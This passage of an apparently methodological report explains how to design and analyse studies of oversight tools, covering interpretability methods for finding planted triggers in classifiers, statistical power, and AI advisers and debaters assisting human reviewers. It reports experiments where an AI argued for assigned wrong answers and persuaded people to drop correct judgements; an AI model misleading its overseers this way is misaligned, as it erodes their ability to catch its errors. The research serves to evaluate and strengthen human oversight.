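The best single method scored 47% overall, or 39% after correcting for guessing. The combined survey scored slightly higher, but the difference may be due to chance.

Several of the scores behind the averages are at ceiling. When the trigger was a sandwich, the two generator methods scored 99% and 100%, so that question could not show which was better. When it was a fork, they scored 98% and 1%. A study with only one of these triggers would have given a very different impression of the methods depending on which one it used.

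On style triggers, the nine single methods averaged 14%, close to chance, but people were not guessing at random. Random guessing would have put nearly all the results for individual triggers between about 6% and 19%, yet of the 36 style results, five were 0% and two were above 40%. The correction for guessing turns 0% into −14%, which is impossible as a share of people who know something. Casper and colleagues suspect that even some of the higher scores were accidental. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, which may have happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

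The results show that none of these methods reliably helped members of the public recognise a style trigger from ten fixed pictures. We can't use them to rank the methods on styles, or to determine whether the pictures contained no useful information or contained information that the participants couldn't use. An engineer who could test guesses on the classifier might have done better. But the researchers note that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, because a classifier learns them so strongly, which makes the methods' failure here discouraging.

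A year later, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported on a contest to do better with the same triggers. One entry, an improved version of a generator method, beat the 49% record. Across the original study and the contest, at least one method had succeeded with each patch and object, but styles remained difficult. The organisers could not say whether the techniques failed to capture styles or crowd workers failed to recognise them.

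A positive control would help separate these explanations. The researchers could show another group real photographs in the jellybean style and ask the same question. If people still chose the wrong option, the question would be at fault. If they chose correctly, the methods' pictures would be the more likely cause.

### Flaws that people don't know to look for

Participants in the survey had the right answer in front of them, but people doing a real audit may never think of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a model that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image. Some explanation methods can confirm that the model uses the tag, but only if the engineer thinks to check an image with the tag in it or to test the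 tag as a possible cause.

In their experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" ready to recommend) to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose who would receive a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants saw only the predictions or one of three explanations: heatmaps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts. The median ratings were:

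| | No warning, normal model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, normal model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the flawed model. When participants were warned, only those who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective against unknown cues.

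The explanations look slightly more useful when the normal model's ratings are considered too. People with heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model one point below the normal one whether or not they had a warning, while people with only the predictions did not. For concept scores, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which used automated tests, reports that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

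### When almost nobody finishes

A carefully planned study can still have a floor effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The study ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

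The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. With about 75 people per group, the study would have had 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed. The actual rates were 6.6% (5 of 76 people) with the internet alone and 5.2% (4 of 77) with language models. These results are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. At an internet-only rate of 6.6%, the study had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion.

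Expert advice and pilot tests had made the tasks look easier than they were. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27% respectively. But one of the three tasks was easier than expected, and 55% of the people with only the internet completed it. Requiring all three tasks made the floor worse, because the completion rate for a sequence can't be higher than the rate for its hardest part. The laboratory in the running example would have the same problem if it counted a search as successful only when the reviewer named the trigger, described the behaviour and explained how the model had learned it.

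### Remedies and their costs

The laboratory can pilot its flaws and keep those with unaided find rates in a target range. With an odds ratio of 2.3, the tool adds 17 to 21 percentage points to any find rate between 20% and 60%, and progressively less outside that range. But in a small pilot with ten reviewers, all ten will miss a flaw with a true find rate of 20% about one time in nine. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer studies, but both require more time from participants, who are scarce. If the laboratory drops every flaw that pilot reviewers miss, it also learns nothing about the flaws for which it most needs a tool.

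Graded hints let reviewers make progress on hard flaws. The laboratory might tell every reviewer after 15 minutes that the flaw involves a trigger, and after 25 minutes that the trigger is a profession. The outcome is then the number of hints a reviewer needs. However, a hint may give away what the tool would have revealed, which makes the tool look less useful. Reviewers also learn from hints what to look for in later models. The laboratory should give hints at the same times in both conditions and separately report flaws found before the first hint.

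Partial credit can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. A reviewer might earn one point for noticing the odd behaviour, another for naming the trigger and a third for predicting when it will appear. For questions with several correct options, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a score based on how many options must be added or removed to reach the right answer. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task in advance, but most milestones came too late in the task to separate people who had made a good start from people who had barely begun, so they also tracked smaller steps. But a tool may help people collect points without helping them find more flaws. An average of 1.5 points out of three could mean that everyone got about halfway, or that half of the reviewers found everything and the rest found nothing.

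Time to discovery is most useful at a ceiling. Searches that end without a find are censored, the statistical term for times known only to be longer than some limit. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Hong and colleagues used, estimates the share of people who would have succeeded by each point in time. Suppose that two of ten reviewers find a flaw after 10 minutes, two others leave after 15, and three of the remaining six find it after 20:

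share still searching after 20 minutes = 8/10 × 3/6 = 40%

The estimated find rate at 20 minutes is therefore 60%, although only five of the ten reviewers found the flaw. The method assumes that the two who left would have done as well as those who stayed. That is reasonable if a fire alarm interrupted them, but not if they gave up because they were stuck. Measuring time to discovery also helps little when a study is at the floor, because if 2% of reviewers find a flaw, the times for the other 98% are censored.

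Including flaws of varied difficulty protects the laboratory against misjudging its reviewers, since at least some flaws should fall in a useful range. However, it also reduces the average effect. If the eight flaws had unaided find rates of 2%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 95%, the same odds ratio of 2.3 would produce an average gain of about 13.5 points, compared with 20 points if every flaw had a find rate of 30%.

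Adaptive selection, which some computerised exams use, gives reviewers a harder flaw after they find one and an easier flaw after they miss one. This avoids spending time on flaws that are far too easy or hard for the person. If the tool works, people who have it will soon face harder flaws, so find rates in the two conditions will move closer together. The laboratory would have to compare estimated skill instead, which requires reliable difficulty ratings for a large stock of models. Even with flaws perfectly matched to a reviewer, four yes-or-no results leave a standard error of about one unit on the skill scale, more than the 0.85 units that the tool adds. Adaptive selection therefore suits studies with dozens of short items much better than studies with half-hour searches.

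## Sample size, statistical analysis and reporting

Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. An effect usually counts as detected if the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Many researchers aim for 80% power.

The laboratory in the running example has 24 reviewers and eight models, which makes 192 searches. These are not 192 independent pieces of evidence, because a reviewer who has found the first three flaws is more likely than average to find the fourth. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this dependence as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. Suppose that it is 0.2. Reviewers' true find rates then have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. (The 15 points assumed in earlier sections would give an ICC of about 0.1.)

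In a parallel-group study, each group of 12 reviewers makes 96 searches. The design effect is the factor by which the dependence increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

The 96 searches provide only as much information as 96 ÷ 2.4 = 40 independent ones. Even if each of the 12 reviewers examined hundreds of models, their searches would never provide more information than 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 independent ones.

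A single search has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the find rate. With true find rates of 50% and 30%, the standard error of the estimated tool effect is

√( (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) × 2.4 ÷ 96 ) = 0.107, or 10.7 points

A significant result therefore requires an estimate of at least 1.96 × 10.7 = 21 points. Since the true effect is 20 points, slightly fewer than half of such studies would reach significance (46% power).

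If the laboratory treated all 192 searches as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 6.9 points and believe that it had 82% power. With a tool that has no effect, this analysis would give a significant result about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

In a crossover without carryover, each reviewer's general skill cancels, which is the source of the saving calculated earlier. Only the other 80% of the variation remains:

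√( (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 96 ) = 0.062, or 6.2 points

An estimate of 12 points is now enough for significance, and power rises to 90%. With an ICC of 0.1, the crossover would have 86% power and the other design 60%, so the crossover's advantage depends heavily on how much reviewers differ.

### Why more reviewers can't replace more models

So far, the calculation assumes that the tool helps equally on every model. Suppose instead that its effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. By the variance formula given earlier, this adds 0.15² ÷ 8 = 0.0028 to the variance of the estimate:

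√( 0.0038 + 0.0028 ) = 0.082, or 8.2 points

Power falls from 90% to 69%:

| Design, with 24 reviewers and eight models | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups, same effect on every model | 10.7 points | 21 points | 46% |
| Parallel groups, effect varies between models | 12.0 | 23 | 39% |
| Crossover, same effect on every model | 6.2 | 12 | 90% |
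| Crossover, effect varies between models | 8.2 | 16 | 69% |

More reviewers would reduce only the 0.0038, so with eight models the standard error can't fall below √0.0028 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points. If the true effect were 10 points, a study with these eight models and a million reviewers would still have less than 50% power to show that the tool works on models of this kind.

If a study uses too few items, adding participants may never give it adequate power, which Judd and colleagues say surprises many researchers. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. In one of their examples, a study tests a medium-sized effect with eight items that account for 30% of the variation in responses. By their formula, its power levels off at about 20% as participants are added.

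Real data also show that a study with fewer items can need more participants. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) estimated power from experiments on how people produce words. For one effect measured online, 45 participants were enough for 80% power with 90 items. With 40 items, the study needed at least 55 to 60 participants, and with 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

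In some studies, the sample size is the number of items rated, so recruiting more raters does not increase it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) asked whether automated scores could predict people's ratings of 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. With that many explanations, the study had 80% power only for correlations of 0.5 or more. The researchers argue that a score with a much weaker correlation would be of little use as a substitute for people anyway. That is a fair defence for a first study that aims to find a substitute, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a score has any value at all.

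The laboratory could double its reviewers to 48, which would raise power from 69% to 83%. Or it could build eight more models and give each half of its 24 reviewers a different set of eight, which would raise power to 79% without taking any more of their time. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement when each response is a burden on participants.

These percentages are somewhat optimistic because they come from the normal curve. The laboratory has to estimate the variation between models from only eight models, so it should use the t distribution, which requires stronger evidence when samples are small. Power in the original crossover then falls from 69% to about 55%, and either way of enlarging the study gives roughly 70%.

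Standard power calculators often leave out items. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies a system that helps people interpret an AI's explanations through conversation. Its advance power calculation assumed a "medium" effect and gave a target of 318 participants, or 53 in each of six conditions. This is much more care than most such studies take. However, the calculation assumed one score per person, while the analysis of how accurately people understood the explanations used a mixed model. The calculation also took its effect size from a statistical convention, which is not evidence of how large an effect a particular tool is likely to have.

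### A mixed model for found and missed flaws

A mixed model is a regression that treats differences between participants and between items as random variation. Because each search ends with the flaw found or missed, the laboratory needs the logistic version, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of finding the flaw = baseline + tool + period + sequence + item set + reviewer + reviewer's own tool effect + model + model's own tool effect

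The first five terms are fixed, so the analysis estimates a separate value for each. For the other four, which are random, the analysis treats the reviewers and models as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary.

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Tool | The average effect of having the tool, which the study sets out to estimate |
| Period | Practice or fatigue that affects everyone equally |
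| Sequence | A difference in average results between reviewers who had the tool first and those who had it second |
| Item set | One set of models being harder than the other |
| Reviewer | Some reviewers finding more flaws than others in both conditions |
| Reviewer's own tool effect | The tool helping some reviewers more than others |
| Model | Some flaws being harder than others in the same set |
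| Model's own tool effect | The tool helping more on some models than on others |

In the statistical language R, the laboratory could write the model as

`found ~ tool + period + sequence + set + (tool | reviewer) + (tool | model)`

Researchers most often leave out the last term, which matters most here. Without it, the analysis would give a significant result about 13% of the time for a tool that has no effect on average but helps on some models and hinders on others. Judd and colleagues have also seen published analyses that treat items as unique to each participant when everyone saw the same ones, an error with much the same consequence.

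With only eight models, the software may fail to find a stable solution. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every random term the data can support, and dropping some of the more complicated ones if the calculation fails. The laboratory should not drop the models' own tool effects to make the calculation work. The plot of the tool effect for each model, recommended earlier, is a simpler check.

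The tool's coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which few readers can interpret. To express the effect in percentage points, the laboratory can use the fitted model to predict the probability of a find in each of the 192 searches, first as if every reviewer had the tool and then as if none did, and subtract the second average from the first.

### Why the sequence term can't be separated from carryover

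A two-period crossover produces four average results, one for each block in each sequence. A model fitted to these averages can estimate only as many fixed terms as there are averages, as the models in Jiang and Chinchilli illustrate. Three of the four terms are the baseline, tool and period, so the model has room for either sequence or unequal carryover.

We can see why by writing the terms as numbers. Let tool be +1 with the tool and −1 without it, and let sequence be +1 for reviewers who had the tool first and −1 for the others. Carryover is 0 in the first block. In the second it is +1 after the tool and −1 after unaided work:

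| | Tool | Sequence | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first, block 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Tool first, block 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tool second, block 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tool second, block 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In every row,

carryover = (sequence − tool) ÷ 2

The carryover column therefore adds no information to the other two. Varying the order of the item sets doesn't help, because the equation still holds in all four groups.

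In the earlier carryover example, a model with a sequence term gives the biased estimate of 16 points, while a model with a carryover term gives the less precise first-block estimate of 20. Penn State's *Disadvantages* therefore advises researchers to deal with unequal carryover when they design the study, not with a statistical test afterwards.

### Simulating power

Formulas become unwieldy once a study has unequal groups, dropouts or several kinds of variation. Simulation handles all of these by running the study many times on a computer:

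1. Make a table with one row per search, listing the reviewer, model, condition, block and sequence.
2. Draw a skill for each reviewer, a difficulty for each model, and a tool effect for each of them.
3. Add up the terms for each row, turn the log odds into a probability and draw "found" or "missed" at random.
4. Fit the planned mixed model and record the estimated tool effect, its confidence interval and whether it is significant.
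5. Repeat the whole process at least 1,000 times with new reviewers and models.

For one row, suppose that the average log odds without the tool are −0.85, which corresponds to 30%. The reviewer is 0.6 better than average and the model 0.4 harder. The tool adds 0.85 on average and another 0.2 on this model:

−0.85 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.4

Log odds of 0.4 correspond to a 60% chance, so the computer records a find with that probability. Random variation pulls the average find rates slightly towards 50%, so the laboratory may have to adjust the starting values until the simulated averages are 30% and 50%.

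The share of simulated runs that give a significant result is the estimated power. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 69% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The laboratory should then repeat the simulation with the average tool effect set to zero. If the analysis finds a significant effect in much more than 5% of these runs, something is wrong with it. The laboratory can also add carryover to the simulated data to see how far the planned analysis's estimate would be from the true effect. *Power Analyses*, a set of workshop materials, shows how to write such simulations in R, including ones for Latin squares and for yes-or-no outcomes.

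Choosing the inputs is the hard part of calculating a sample size, because few published studies report how much a tool's effect varied between items, and a pilot with a handful of models gives only a rough estimate. It's better to try several plausible values for this variation, such as 5, 15 and 25 points, than to rely on one.

### Exaggerated and wrong-signed results

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In the parallel-group study whose tool effect varies between models, the true effect is 20 points, but an estimate has to reach 23 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is an overestimate.

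Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two quantities for any study. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The table applies both ideas to the running example, with a true effect of either 20 or 5 points:

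| Design | True effect | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | 20 points | 39% | 32 points | under 0.1% |
| Crossover | 20 | 69% | 24 | under 0.1% |
| Parallel groups | 5 | 7% | 28 | 12% |
| Crossover | 5 | 9% | 20 | 5% |

A reader who saw only a significant estimate of 28 or 30 points from the parallel-group study could not tell whether the tool was very good or nearly useless. At 80% power, significant estimates exaggerate the true effect by only 12% on average. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and that estimates with the wrong sign become a problem below about 10%.

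Their main example shows that even with a large sample, a statistically significant result can be misleading if the true effect is tiny. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

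*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, however, argues that these quantities help neither to design studies properly nor to interpret the results, and recommends instead testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size. (Type M, for magnitude, is another name for exaggeration.) *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (Lakens, 2025), by one of the same authors, points out that Gelman himself now describes the value of the two ideas as mainly rhetorical. Significant results with the wrong sign can also never make up more than 2.5% of all studies, and they form a large share of the significant results only when hardly any study is significant.

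The critics have the stronger argument about study design, because both quantities depend on the true effect, which is unknown. But the warning about exaggeration matters for a laboratory that bases its sample size on a reported result for a competitor's tool or on its own small pilot. Gelman and Carlin caution that such estimates tend to be too large, so the next study will be too small.

### What a null result can show

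Suppose the crossover estimates the tool effect at 6 points, with a standard error of 8.2. This is not statistically significant, but it would be wrong to report that the tool made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 22 points, which includes the 20-point effect the laboratory had hoped for.

Some researchers interpret a null result using a power calculation, which describes what the study's design could detect, without using its results. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), 100 people in two groups compared methods meant to make an AI better at inferring what users think and want, and showed no strong or consistent preference. Because the study had enough participants to detect even weak agreement, the researchers concluded that any differences were probably subtle. That reasoning is sensible, but a confidence interval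 is more informative because it shows which effects remain plausible given the data.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a tool makes no worthwhile difference. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The laboratory first decides on the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 points. It then tests whether the effect is greater than −10 and whether it is less than +10. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, it can treat the two conditions as practically equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. Here the interval runs from −7 to 19, so the study has not shown that the tool helps or that it makes no worthwhile difference.

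Equivalence is hard to show with few models. Even with unlimited reviewers, a study of eight models has a standard error of 5.3 points, and the 90% interval extends 8.7 points either side of the estimate. The test would show equivalence only if the estimate fell within 1.3 points of zero, which would happen less than one time in five for a tool with no effect. To raise that chance to 80%, the laboratory would need at least 20 models.

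A positive result is more convincing when its whole interval lies above the same threshold. An estimate of 20 points with a standard error of 8.2 is significantly different from zero, but its 90% interval starts at 7 points, so the benefit could still be too small to justify the tool's cost. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* found that psychology researchers who tested against a minimum effect often didn't justify it properly, and some chose it after collecting their data. The laboratory could base its threshold on costs, for instance by working out how many extra flaws found per hundred searches would justify paying for the reviewers' training and the computing power.

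### Preregistration, exclusions and dropout

Preregistration means publishing the dated plan before collecting data. Its main benefit is that it stops researchers from choosing, often without noticing, whichever analysis makes the tool look best. The laboratory could score its reviewers on the first guess or on any guess, count partial credit or not, and analyse both blocks or just the first. If it tried five independent analyses of a useless tool at the 5% significance level, it would have a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

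The plan should specify the estimand, the main outcome, the marking rules, the number of reviewers and models, and the exact mixed model. It should also specify what the laboratory will do if the mixed model can't be fitted, because it is especially tempting to decide this after seeing the results. Researchers can still run other analyses if they label the results as exploratory.

Exclusions need rules of the same kind. As with the comprehension checks discussed earlier, screening people before assigning them to a condition is safest. Attention checks are usually safe if they are identical in every condition and remove few people. *Explanation Navigator* lost four of its 320 participants this way. Excluding reviewers who hardly opened the tool would be a mistake. In a parallel-group study, it removes the least engaged people from one group but leaves their counterparts in the other. In a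 crossover, it means the study estimates the tool's effect only on people who like using it.

Dropout is a more serious problem. Suppose two of the 12 reviewers who start with the tool leave the study when they have to give it up. The true average difference between the conditions is larger if they would have found none of the four remaining flaws than if they would have found all four. The crossover estimate differs by 8 points between these extremes, as much as its standard error.

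A mixed model can use the first-block results of reviewers who left, so the laboratory doesn't have to discard them. This gives a fair estimate only if the missing results follow the same pattern as those of similar reviewers who stayed. In their 2019 guidelines for reporting crossover trials, Dwan and colleagues recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on this assumption. The laboratory can fill in the missing results at random many times, each time assuming that those who left would have done somewhat worse than those who stayed, and see whether they still find a tool effect.

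### What to report

CONSORT is a checklist of 25 items for reports of randomised trials, which many medical journals ask researchers to follow. The version by Dwan and colleagues adapts 14 of them to crossovers. Most carry over directly to a study of an oversight tool:

| CONSORT item | What the laboratory should report |
|---|---|
| 1a, title | That the study is a randomised crossover |
| 3a, design | Why a crossover suits this tool, the length of the blocks and breaks, and why carryover should be negligible |
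| 7a, sample size | The power calculation, including the expected correlation between a reviewer's results in the two conditions |
| 8a and 10, randomisation | How a computer drew the sequences, and who recruited and assigned the reviewers |
| 12a, analysis | How the analysis compares reviewers with themselves, and how it deals with period effects and missing results |
| 13a and 13b, flow and losses | How many reviewers started and finished each block in each sequence, and why any left |
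| 15, baseline | Reviewers' experience, listed by sequence |
| 16, numbers analysed | How many reviewers contribute to each result |
| 17a, results | The tool effect with its confidence interval, and the find rate for each condition in each block |
| 19, harms | Unintended effects, such as more false alarms on clean models |
| 20, limitations | Possible carryover and losses between blocks |

The requirement to justify the design (item 3a) is the hardest to meet. A laboratory that answers it honestly for a tool that explains a model's behaviour may well conclude that it should have chosen another design.

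Reporting the find rate for each condition in each block lets readers calculate the period effect and the first-block comparison. Dwan and colleagues also want researchers to publish the correlation between a participant's two results, which later teams need for their own power calculations. How the title describes the study design matters too, because such labels can mislead. Dwan and colleagues cite a review in which 17 of 72 trials registered as crossovers had not randomised people to a sequence.

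CONSORT gives little guidance on reporting items, since most drug trials have nothing equivalent to the eight models. The laboratory should add how its engineers chose and built the models, how many it discarded and why, and the tool's effect for each model. It should also report how much the effect varied between models, so that others can plan how many models to use.

### How often crossovers fall short

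Medicine has used crossover trials for decades, but reports of them often omit essential information. Mills and colleagues audited 116 publications from December 2000, which covered 127 trials with a median of 15 participants. Only 26 trials (20%) reported a sample size calculation, and only eight of those calculations accounted for the paired results from each patient. The methods sections of 71% did not address carryover, and only 29% of the reports gave a standard error or confidence interval.

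Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Four reports gave a reason for choosing a crossover design. Sixty (72%) presented the results as if they came from a parallel-group trial, with one average for each treatment and no information about differences within patients. Only 19 (23%) gave a measure of precision that accounted for the pairing. Of the 62 trials with missing data, 52 left out the patients concerned.

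Many of these researchers had analysed their data correctly. Mills and colleagues found a paired analysis in 95% of trials. But readers can't recover the precision of a paired analysis from results presented as if they came from separate groups. If the laboratory reported its crossover this way, a reader who treated the two conditions as separate groups of 24 people would calculate a standard error of 8.8 points instead of 6.2, even if the tool effect didn't vary between models. Both audits cover trials published before the CONSORT extension, so reporting may have improved since.

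Many user studies of AI have few participants, which limits the effects they can detect. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. If 16 reviewers are split into two parallel groups and each reviewer examines eight models, with an ICC of 0.2, a tool would have to raise the find rate by about 37 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

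## When the tool is itself an AI: advice, critiques and debate

So far, the laboratory's tool has described what happens inside a model and left reviewers to decide what it means. AI advisers, critics and debaters give reviewers an opinion. A reviewer who would have missed a flaw can accept the AI's verdict, but that verdict may be wrong and may lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement.

Reviewers with such a tool may improve only because they copy an AI that is better at the task than they are. If so, the laboratory could use the AI's verdicts directly and save the reviewers' time. A study therefore has to measure how well people and the AI perform separately and together, all on the same cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) allows this comparison. Participants reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without an AI assistant, in separate rooms, and the researchers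 recorded which cases the AI itself would have flagged. However, when the ten minutes for a case ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so an assistant that only made people faster could also change how accurate they seemed.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

Suppose the laboratory builds an AI reviewer that examines a model and calls it flawed or sound. Over 100 models, it is right about 80. People working alone are right about 70, made up of 60 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. When they see the AI's verdict first, they do this:

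| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 models) | 76, all correct | 4, all wrong |
| AI wrong (20 models) | 16, all wrong | 4, all correct |

Together they are right about 76 + 4 = 80 models, which is 10 points better than people alone but no better than the AI alone. A study without an AI-alone baseline would report this as a success. On the 20 models that the AI got wrong, which are the reason for having a human overseer, people's accuracy fell from 50% to 20%.

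Under-reliance means overruling the AI when it is right, and over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. The table alone overstates over-reliance, because people would have misjudged 10 of the 20 models without the advice. The advice accounts for the other six errors.

The same thing happens with real people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them people with mainstream views of the pandemic and half sceptics. In one condition, known as consultancy, a single AI argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it, so it was right about half the time. People answered before and after questioning it. Their average accuracy barely moved, but the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report allow a split:

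| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| All | 448 | 61% | 60% |

People who started with the right answer and then heard the AI argue against it gave it up half the time.

### Choosing how often the AI is wrong

The average effect of advice depends on how often the AI errs:

average change = share right × change when right + share wrong × change when wrong

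In the invented example, people gain 20 points when the AI is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, so the average change is 80% × 20 − 20% × 30 = 10 points. If people behaved the same way but the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the study would find an average gain of 17.5 points, and if it were wrong 50% of the time, an average loss of 5.

How often the adviser is wrong can reverse the ranking of two tools. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate, in which two AIs argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. They conclude that debate beats a single adviser by 10 points. But if the adviser had been right 80% of the time and people had responded to it as they did in the study, they would have scored about 75%, better than with debate. Debate would give higher accuracy only if the adviser were wrong more than about 30% of the time.

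Researchers should choose the AI's error rate deliberately and report it. A rate of 50% measures responses to correct and incorrect advice equally well, whereas a reviewer who judges 40 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time will see only two errors. But people notice how reliable an adviser is, so their behaviour with one that is wrong half the time may be a poor guide to how they would treat one that is nearly always right.

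The origin of the errors also matters, because an AI instructed to defend a wrong answer may be more or less convincing than one that reached the wrong answer by itself. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal content under EU law, randomised the kind of error in the AI's advice and also gave each of the 300 people with AI help one trial with correct advice. A design like this can show which kinds of mistake people catch, but not how much the advice would help in ordinary use.

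### Advice that is right three times in four

Both studies in *Confirmation bias* fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% and told participants that the AI was right most of the time. Each question had two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few people would already know the answers.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then again after chatting with an AI. Half of them could also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat. The researchers hoped this would stop people from settling too early on the answer the AI preferred.

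| First study | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| AI alone | 75% |
| People after the chat | 69% |
| People after the chat, with arguments for both answers | 73% |

The chat helped, but people would have done better by copying the AI's answers. The arguments did not help significantly overall, though they did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. This is the study's most interesting result, but it is also one of the least secure, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and each person saw only one such question. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

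A live chatbot also makes it harder to say when the AI was wrong, because it can change its answer during the chat. The researchers judged the AI by the answer it had given before the study. In 72 conversations, the person answered correctly although the AI's earlier answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the AI had argued for the right answer during the chat. Sorting conversations by what the AI told each person would avoid this mismatch, but what the AI says depends partly on how well the person asks. The earlier answer is therefore the safer basis for comparing conditions, as long as the study also reports how often the AI departed from it.

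The second study gave people a much better chance to catch errors. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without any AI also scored 73%.

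This comparison can't rule out an effect of the AI, because the ten people without it were not part of the random assignment and the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from about 64% to 82%. The standard deviation of their scores was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten beat all 106 people with AI, and two others did worse than almost everyone. People who saw the AI's answers scored close to the AI itself, as they would if they mostly deferred to it.

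Research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that people took any detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. The list may have failed for a simpler reason, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help. In the first wave, participants with the list did significantly worse than those without it (72% versus 74%). They did not do significantly worse in the second wave, but the researchers had added $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the time rules, so it is unclear which change mattered, if either did.

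### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. Specially trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. The tool was an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1%.

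The researchers first divided the sentences between the AI and people. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. People judged the other 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The combination was right 89.3% of the time over the whole set, slightly better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little.

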